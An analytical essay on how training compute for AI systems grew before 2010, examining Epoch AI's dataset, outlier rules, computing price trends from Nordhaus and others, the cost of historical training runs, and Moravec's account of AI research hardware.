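Epoch AI lists only ten systems from 1967 to 1985, and only three have compute figures: the cognitron, the neocognitron and the pole-balancing system ASE+ACE. None of the three was an attempt to train something as large as possible. IBM trained speech recognisers in the 1970s, but the table has no entry for them. If a few large runs went unrecorded, the flat stretch could be much shorter than it appears.

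But they would have to be very large to restore steady growth at the average rate. Starting from 7.2 × 10⁸ operations in March 1960 and doubling every 20.5 months, the record would have reached 3 × 10¹³ by October 1986, nearly twice the figure listed for TD-Gammon, from 1992. A run of that size is not impossible, but it would have used more than a thousand times the compute of NETtalk, which took days on a minicomputer in 1987.

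Some of the figures for 1959 and 1960 are probably too high, which could also make a period of growth look flat. But even starting from the lower count for Samuel's program, 1.7 × 10⁸ operations, the leading figure would only have quadrupled by late 1986.

The length of the flat stretch is therefore uncertain, but the figures for the leading systems do not fit well with steady doubling every 20 months from 1960. Training compute may have grown more for typical systems than for leading ones, since the early 1960s also produced very small systems such as ADALINE, but there are too few figures from the 1970s to tell what was typical then.

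The rate is well supported as an average over the decades before 2010, but it is less clear that compute grew at this rate for long at any time, since the average combines a period of little measurable growth with one of faster growth. This matters when researchers use the old rate to project future growth. Epoch AI's projection of the next 70 years of training compute assumes that today's rapid growth will "revert to the historically more common trend associated with Moore's law". Its simulations place that change 8 to 18 years ahead.

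### Selection by fame

Epoch AI drew its early entries from textbooks and reviews, so most are systems that later authors remembered. This selection would change the slope of the trend line only if the relationship between a system's compute and its chance of being remembered changed over time. Otherwise, it would shift the whole line up or down.

Sevilla and colleagues expect a larger sample to include more of the less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. Adding such papers evenly across the decades would not affect the doubling time. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, so they argue that a larger sample would probably add more small systems near the end of the period. That would flatten the trend line and make the doubling time slightly longer.

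The doubling time has not lengthened as predicted. With 62 systems in the current table instead of 19, it is 20.5 months instead of 21.3, a difference well within the uncertainty. This is only a partial test of the prediction because the systems Epoch AI added also had to be notable in some way.

Their reply on notability is less convincing. Sevilla and colleagues say notable systems are more likely to be large and recent, and that including more of them lengthens the estimated doubling time. For the years before 2010, an excess of large recent systems should shorten it, because the trend line would be steeper. They may have had the period after 2015 in mind, when the very largest systems grew more slowly than the rest.

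The direction of the bias is also hard to predict from known omissions. The table leaves out large runs from the late 1980s and the 1990s, including Warp's road-following network, the later version of TD-Gammon and the Berkeley speech network, as well as smaller systems such as ALVINN. A corrected dataset adds these four systems and two speech recognisers, SPHINX and IBM's from 2006. It drops Google's two models and uses the operation counts for the zip-code network, LSTM and Bengio's AP news model. Its 66 systems give a doubling time of 21.1 months.

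That result is reassuring about the average, but the added systems are only those whose developers published enough detail for an estimate. Commercial systems are a larger unknown. Sevilla and colleagues note that their data come mostly from academic publications because less information is available about closed commercial work. A company that trained a large fraud detector or character reader in 1985 had little reason to publish the system's size.

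Only about half of the systems Epoch AI lists from before 2010 have a compute figure. Support vector machines, film recommenders and other systems that don't use neural networks often lack one, especially after 2000. The fitted line therefore describes the systems whose compute is easiest to calculate, and nobody knows whether training compute for the others grew at the same rate.

### Removing the low outliers

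Sevilla and colleagues removed systems with unusually low compute before fitting their lines. They excluded a system if the logarithm of its compute was more than two standard deviations below the average logarithm for other systems published within a year and a half of it.

The rule removed five of the 123 systems in the full dataset, according to the paper's methods section, although a chart in the same paper marks seven. Many of the excluded systems came from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek, so the rule probably affected recent decades more. Sevilla and colleagues deliberately kept unusually high systems because they wanted to study the models that were pushing the limits. They admit that they chose the outliers by eye before setting the threshold.

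Removing only low values could bias the slope if most of them came from one end of the period. In Epoch AI's table they do not. Five systems from before 2010 clearly fail the test:

- ADALINE, 1960
- McGill University's speech network, 1988
- the network that predicted how cancer drugs work, 1992
- JPMAX, 1994
- the graph neural network, 2008

Without them, the doubling time falls from 20.5 months to 20.1, and R² rises from 0.69 to 0.77, the same value as in the published fit. The rule therefore makes the growth look more regular without changing its rate much.

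The test also works poorly where data are sparse. Theseus is about 240 times below the line, further than ADALINE, but it cannot fail the test because the table has no compute figure for any other system within a year and a half of it.

### How independent the two analyses are

Sevilla and colleagues reached a rate similar to OpenAI's, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent analyses would give. The two analyses share their estimation methods, so any weakness in those methods affects both results. Both also include the perceptron, NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon.

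Some figures may also have passed directly from one dataset to the other. In its guide, Epoch AI thanks the *AI and compute* researchers but gives no reason, so the acknowledgement does not show that anyone copied compute figures. The perceptron is the most likely case, because its figure is just below the lowest marked level on OpenAI's chart. Epoch AI's records have a notes field for the reasoning behind each estimate, but the database description does not give the source of the perceptron's figure, so the copying is unconfirmed. If it happened, the two analyses share the figure that most affects OpenAI's growth rate before 1987.

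The newer entries in Epoch AI's table provide a better check. Of its 62 compute figures from before 2010, 44 are for systems missing from the reference list of the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, so Epoch AI probably added them later. A line fitted to those 44 alone gives a doubling time of 20 months, with an interval of 16 to 27. They include neither Theseus nor the Mark I Perceptron, and they start in 1960 with the high figure for simulated perceptrons. The average rate therefore does not depend on the few famous systems in the early analyses. The check is not fully independent, because the newer figures come from the same project and follow the same estimation rules.

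## Why training compute stayed near Moore's law

The usual explanation for the slow growth of training compute before 2010 is that research groups had fixed budgets and trained each system on a single machine, so a training run could grow only as fast as computers became cheaper. Testing this explanation requires separating the price of computing from the amount researchers spent on it.

### Price, spending and utilisation

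The compute of a training run is the product of three quantities:

training compute = price-performance × spending × utilisation

Price-performance here means the number of operations a dollar buys on a machine running at peak speed. Spending is the value of the machine time a training run uses. If a machine costs one dollar an hour and has a peak speed of 10 million FLOP/s, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁰ operations. A 100-hour run on that machine at 17% utilisation performs 6.1 × 10¹¹ operations.

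Training compute follows price-performance only if spending and utilisation stay constant, or if changes in one cancel changes in the other. If a group halves its spending whenever the price of computing halves, its training compute doesn't grow. Spending is the machine's hourly cost multiplied by the hours it runs, so a group can spend more by using a bigger machine or by running it for longer.

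Utilisation probably fell from nearly half the advertised speed for one of the 1989 digit readers to a few per cent of peak for LeNet-5 and Bengio's AP news model. Part of that drop comes from how manufacturers rated their machines. A price series based on how fast computers complete real tasks avoids most of the problem, because it already includes much of the lost speed.

### How fast computing became cheaper

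In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. For machines from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, his measure of speed combines calculation time with memory, word length and the time taken to read and write data. For later machines, it relies on standard test programs.

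Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022 by matching processors' test scores with their prices, and added a separate series for graphics chips. They give rates of price decline in base-10 logarithms, which are easy to misread as percentages. Their rate of 19.5 for 2000–2005 means that computing became 36% cheaper each year.

| Period | Series | Time for a dollar to buy twice as much |
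|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus, whole computers | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus, whole computers | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus, whole computers | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus, whole computers | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus, whole computers | 14 months |
| 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton, processors | 19 months |
| 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, processors | 40 months |
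| 2006–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, graphics chips | 25 months |

The two series differ for the early 2000s, partly because one uses the price of whole computers and the other uses the price of the processor alone. The result also depends on the test used, and for 2000–2005 the four tests that Coyle and Hampton used give doubling times from 14 to 33 months. The tests with longer doubling times time a single task, while those with shorter ones count how many tasks the whole machine completes in a given time. A training program that used only one processor core therefore gained less than the average suggests.

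Rates of change are safer to use than absolute prices. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the cost axis in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's work seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's 2007 article also gives a cost for the 1950s that is 100 times what its own growth rates imply.

The long series joins several different measures of speed, so it could have diverged from the speed of plain arithmetic. Nordhaus checked this by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell. By this test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the 410 billion in his index.

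The series for the whole period uses Nordhaus's rates up to 2006 and Coyle and Hampton's processor rate after that. The training compute figures below are fits to Epoch AI's table, excluding Theseus.

| Period | Price-performance doubled every | Training compute doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1986 | 23 months | 63 months |
| 1987–2009 | 14 months | 15 months |
| 1957–2009 | 18 months | 21 months |

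Over the whole period, a fixed budget would have produced slightly faster growth in training compute than the table of systems shows. The difference adds up to a factor of about 30 over 53 years, but it is within the uncertainty of the fit. The fixed-budget explanation also fits the years after 1987 well.

For the first thirty years, training compute grew much more slowly than the amount of computing a dollar could buy. Between 1957 and 1986, the computing a dollar bought rose about 40,000-fold, while the fitted line for training compute rose about 50-fold. Even the fastest growth in training compute consistent with the early data, a doubling every 26 months, was slower than the growth in computing per dollar. Over this period, researchers must have come to spend much less per run or to use their machines much less efficiently.

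Training compute that "tracked Moore's law" by doubling every 24 months was falling behind what a constant budget could buy, which the comparison with Moore's law hides. Over 53 years, a quantity growing at that rate ends up about 300 times lower than one growing as fast as price-performance did. Nordhaus takes Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, and still finds that computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than that between 1982 and 2001.

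### What three training runs cost

Spending on individual runs can also be estimated directly. Nordhaus assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, which makes an hour of machine time cost one ten-thousandth of the purchase price. The IBM 704 sold for about $2 million, so an hour on it cost about $200.

Rents give a similar figure. The history page *IBM 704* lists the rent as $33,000 to $45,500 a month. According to Strickland's *IBM Rental Practice*, IBM's monthly rents covered one shift, or 176 hours a month, so the hourly rate was $188 to $259. In the forum thread *1950s computers*, an engineer who serviced 704s at Lockheed in 1957 recalls a rate of $350 an hour.

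The hardware prices for the other two runs are assumed to be $20,000 for the IBM workstation that trained TD-Gammon and $2,000 for a PC with the graphics card that trained Raina's deep belief network. The running time for TD-Gammon is also an estimate, based on a workstation that sustained ten million FLOP/s. US consumer prices rose about 7.4-fold from 1959 to 2009 and about 1.6-fold from 1991 to 2009.

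| Run | Machine price | Hours | Cost at the time | Cost in 2009 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | $2 million | 10 | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0, 1991 | $20,000 | 336 | $670 | $1,100 |
| Deep belief network, 2009 | $2,000 | 24 | $5 | $5 |

Across these three runs, spending per run fell about 3,000-fold while training compute rose about 2.3 million-fold, so a dollar bought about 7 billion times as many operations in 2009 as in 1959. The price series gives about 10 billion for the same years, which is closer agreement than would be expected from such rough inputs.

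The 2009 researchers could have paid for 3,000 days on such a PC with the amount that Samuel's ten hours were worth. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figure, the PC would have performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, more than six times the total for AlexNet in 2012.

The assumed prices do not affect the order. A $5,000 PC would raise the last figure to $12, and a workstation priced between $10,000 and $50,000 would put TD-Gammon 1.0 between about $500 and $2,600. The difference is less clear for version 2.1, which trained for nearly ten weeks. It would have cost about $4,900 on a $20,000 workstation and $12,000 on a $50,000 one, and the higher figure is not much less than the cost of Samuel's run.

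Samuel's figure is the price a customer would have paid. He ran his program at night on machines that IBM was testing before delivery, so the company gave up very little. The table therefore overstates the fall in what institutions gave up for a run.

TD-Gammon also used far more compute than was typical. Training the median system listed for 1992–1998 on the same workstation would have taken about half a day and cost about $25 at the time. Much of the fall from $1,100 to $5 therefore comes from choosing such a large run for 1991.

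The same rule gives costs for several other runs. Training NETtalk for 2.7 days on a VAX cost about $1,200 in 2009 dollars, assuming the machine cost $100,000. Training the road-following network for 3.5 hours on the $350,000 Warp cost about $220. Assuming $2,000 per processor, training the AP news model on 40 processors cost about $4,800, and training Google's larger language model of 2007 cost about $7,500.

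Spending on an ordinary single-machine run fell enormously, while spending on the most expensive runs fell until the 1980s and then partly recovered, so "fixed budget" describes neither pattern well. None of the later runs priced here reached the value of Samuel's ten hours of machine time.

### Half a minute on the fastest computer

Comparing training runs with the fastest computers of the time also helps measure how far researchers used less compute than was available. In 1959 the two were close, since Samuel used the 704, which was among the largest machines in existence, for ten hours. The table shows the compute of some later runs divided by the speed of a leading supercomputer from about the same year.

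| Run | Training compute | Speed of a leading computer (FLOP/s) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ (1993) | 5 minutes |
| LSTM, 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 10¹² (1997) | half a minute |
| Largest Berkeley speech network, 1998 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹² (1998) | 100 minutes |
| Deep belief network, 2009 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ (2006) | 4 seconds |

These times measure capacity, and nobody could have trained the systems that quickly. The supercomputers of the 1990s were this fast because they divided their work among thousands of processors. An LSTM with a few thousand weights processes a sequence one step at a time, which leaves little work to divide. Nordhaus adds that manufacturers probably tuned these machines to the test used to rank them.

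Supercomputers also cost more per operation than ordinary machines, so a group with a fixed budget was right to buy ordinary ones. Nordhaus estimates that IBM's Blue Horizon, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per operation as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

Still, the sums were small. A $20 million supercomputer cost $2,000 an hour, so the LSTM run would have cost about $18 at full speed, which would have taken half a minute. Even if the program had used only a thousandth of the machine's speed, the run would have taken nine hours and cost $18,000, or about $24,000 in 2009 dollars. That is roughly 60% more than Samuel's run cost. A laboratory with access to such a machine could have justified that for an important experiment. Few AI researchers had access, and they had little reason to ask for it, since a workstation could do the same run in weeks.

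### Moravec's thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he writes, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

He traces this to the machines that laboratories bought:

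| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | $2 million |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars (Moravec's description) |
| 1970s | PDP-10, often ageing | Not given |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Basic personal computer | $1,000 |

In the 1950s there were only a few AI centres, and they had some of the largest computers. As the field grew, more groups had to share the money. They used each improvement in price-performance to buy cheaper machines, and eventually every researcher had one. According to Moravec, the price of an AI computer reached its lowest point in 1990. After that, improvements went into speed, and the power available to an individual program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

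The move to cheaper machines would explain why training compute rose so little before 1987 and so quickly afterwards. A laboratory could replace a $2 million mainframe with a $1,000 personal computer only once. After that, it could save little more by buying a cheaper machine, so the same improvement in price-performance gave it more compute per run.

Moravec understates how much faster the computers used for AI became between the 704 and the 1980s. He credits the 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but Samuel's timings imply only about 0.04 MIPS. The 1-MIPS machines of the 1980s were therefore about 25 times as fast. The gain in floating-point arithmetic was closer to tenfold, from 12,000 operations per second on the 704 to the 120,000 that NETtalk's program sustained on a VAX.

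His main point still holds after the correction. A $1,000 personal computer 25 times as fast as a $2 million mainframe gives 50,000 times as much computing per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. Researchers took this gain as a 2,000-fold drop in price and only a 25-fold increase in speed.

Moravec relies mostly on his own knowledge of AI laboratories, especially Stanford's, where he worked in the 1970s. He had also long advocated bigger computers for AI. He writes about AI programs of every kind, most of which did not learn. But Epoch AI's later, separate record of learning systems fits his account, since it lists no system between 1960 and NETtalk in 1987 that used more training compute than the simulated perceptrons of 1960.

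Computer chess was the main visible exception. Its publicity value led IBM, Cray and other companies to lend chess programmers their best machines. Moravec also cites oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the returns justified the expense. These exceptions suggest that AI researchers could have used much faster computers if someone had been willing to pay.

### Booms and AI winters

OpenAI, by contrast, found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959, and concluded that AI winters and periods of excitement had little effect on it. Thirty years at that rate would have multiplied training compute by about 33,000. Yet a footnote in OpenAI's analysis cites the section of Moravec's article that describes thirty years of almost no growth.

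Moravec's evidence for the growth itself is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's chart has no data points between the perceptron and NETtalk, so growth could have paused for a long time in that period without the chart showing it.

According to Moravec, the computing power of a typical AI program stayed roughly the same through several swings in funding. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 encouraged the US government to support AI at a moderate level. Around 1970, disappointing results and the end of the Vietnam war brought a sharp fall in military-related support, and the main laboratories had to make do with old equipment. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s.

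Extra funding in the 1980s mainly paid for more research groups and more machines, so the boom did little to increase the compute used in a single training run. This agrees with OpenAI's claim. The AI winter that began in the late 1980s did not stop growth in training compute, because by then the computers researchers could easily afford were improving quickly.

The funding slump of the 1970s probably prolonged the pause, but it cannot be the whole cause, since the pause began before the slump and continued through the recovery. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in the decade only because Digital Equipment Corporation donated it. With better funding, the large laboratories might have replaced their PDP-10s sooner and trained larger systems, but there are too few figures for the decade to measure the effect.

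### Limited machines and limited spending

OpenAI suggests that the trend it found came from limits on the compute researchers could use and from how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments.

Access to computers was restricted at first, as ownership of the IBM 704 shows. IBM found 123 customers for it, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*. A US Army survey, BRL's *IBM 704* (1961), lists many of their installations. Most belonged to the armed forces, government laboratories, aircraft and missile makers, and other large companies, with only a few at universities. The list includes two early centres of machine learning, IBM and Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory.

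Machine time was a constraint even at IBM, where Samuel limited his checkers program to about 30 seconds a move because a deeper search made games "unduly costly". He also decided against collecting the library of positions that rote learning needed, 20 times larger than the one he had, because this would have taken "an inordinate amount of play".

The faster growth after 2012 further supports this explanation. OpenAI attributes it mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In 2018 it believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. The 704 that Samuel used had cost more, adjusted for inflation. The later runs differed in using the hardware for days or weeks instead of ten hours.

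Limited access to computers cannot explain why the largest training runs of 1986 were so small. At the speed NETtalk's program reached, a VAX could have trained the larger back-propagation demonstration in about an hour and a half. In a week it could have performed 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, 100 times the record at the time. Few researchers could have had a VAX to themselves for a week, because several users often shared one, but a tenth of that time would have been enough for a run ten times the record.

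### Patience

The length of training runs changed little after 1987. NETtalk took a few days, the digit readers of 1989 about three days, LeNet-5 two to three days, and the largest Berkeley speech network and the AP news model three weeks each. By Epoch AI's figures, compute grew about 60,000-fold between NETtalk and the AP news model, but running time grew only about eightfold. Faster processors, and more of them, account for the rest of the increase in compute.

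Limiting training runs to a few weeks makes sense for research because a group rarely gets a design right the first time. The Berkeley group ran scores of trainings in six months. If each had taken three months, the project would have lasted many years. When researchers accept runs of days or weeks on whatever computer they have, their training compute will rise at about the same rate as the speed of ordinary computers, even if nobody plans a budget.

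The prospect of faster machines does not explain the limit. When speed doubles every 14 months, waiting for a faster computer finishes a run sooner only if the run would take more than about 20 months on the current one. Runs of three weeks were far too short to benefit from waiting.

How long researchers were willing to wait explains little about training compute before 1987, however. Samuel's program learned in a working day, ADALINE needed about an afternoon, and the demonstrations of 1986 could have finished in an hour or two. These runs ended because the system had learned the task or stopped improving.

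### Small datasets

Many early systems had little training data. More compute would not have helped the family-trees network much, for example, because extra passes through its 104 facts would soon have stopped improving it.

Datasets were small partly because computers had little memory. Moravec observes that computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS. The 7,291 digits that trained the zip-code network take up about 1.9 megabytes at one byte per pixel, more than a typical 1-MIPS machine could hold in memory. As machines became faster, their memory also grew, so they could hold larger training sets.

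Computing time was a more likely limit than data for Samuel's program and TD-Gammon, which generated their own data, and for the AP news model, which further training might well have improved.

### Methods that did not reward more compute

Before back-propagation spread in 1986, most learning systems gained little from more computing. The perceptron's rule could train only one layer, and a network without hidden layers stopped improving at 82% on NETtalk's task no matter how long it trained. Samuel thought his tests had reached "the stage of diminishing returns". He wanted the program to invent its own features for judging a position, and more machine time would not have achieved that.

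Many leading researchers also believed that speed was not the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and argued that the electronics industry could already supply more computing power than researchers had.

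This explanation fits the timing best. NETtalk, in 1987, used about 40 times as much training compute as the small demonstrations of 1986, on the same class of machine. The hardware had barely changed, but researchers now had a method that could make use of longer training and a task that needed it.

This explanation is less convincing for the 1990s. The NETtalk and Berkeley experiments had already measured the benefits of scale, yet few other groups went on to do training runs as large as Berkeley's.

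Researchers had good reasons not to increase training compute faster than Moore's law. Quadrupling the compute reduced the Berkeley networks' errors by only about a tenth, and the system built on the largest network still performed worse than a conventional recogniser. The price of computing was halving about every 14 months, so a group that spent a little over two years working on its methods could then run the larger network for what the smaller one had cost.
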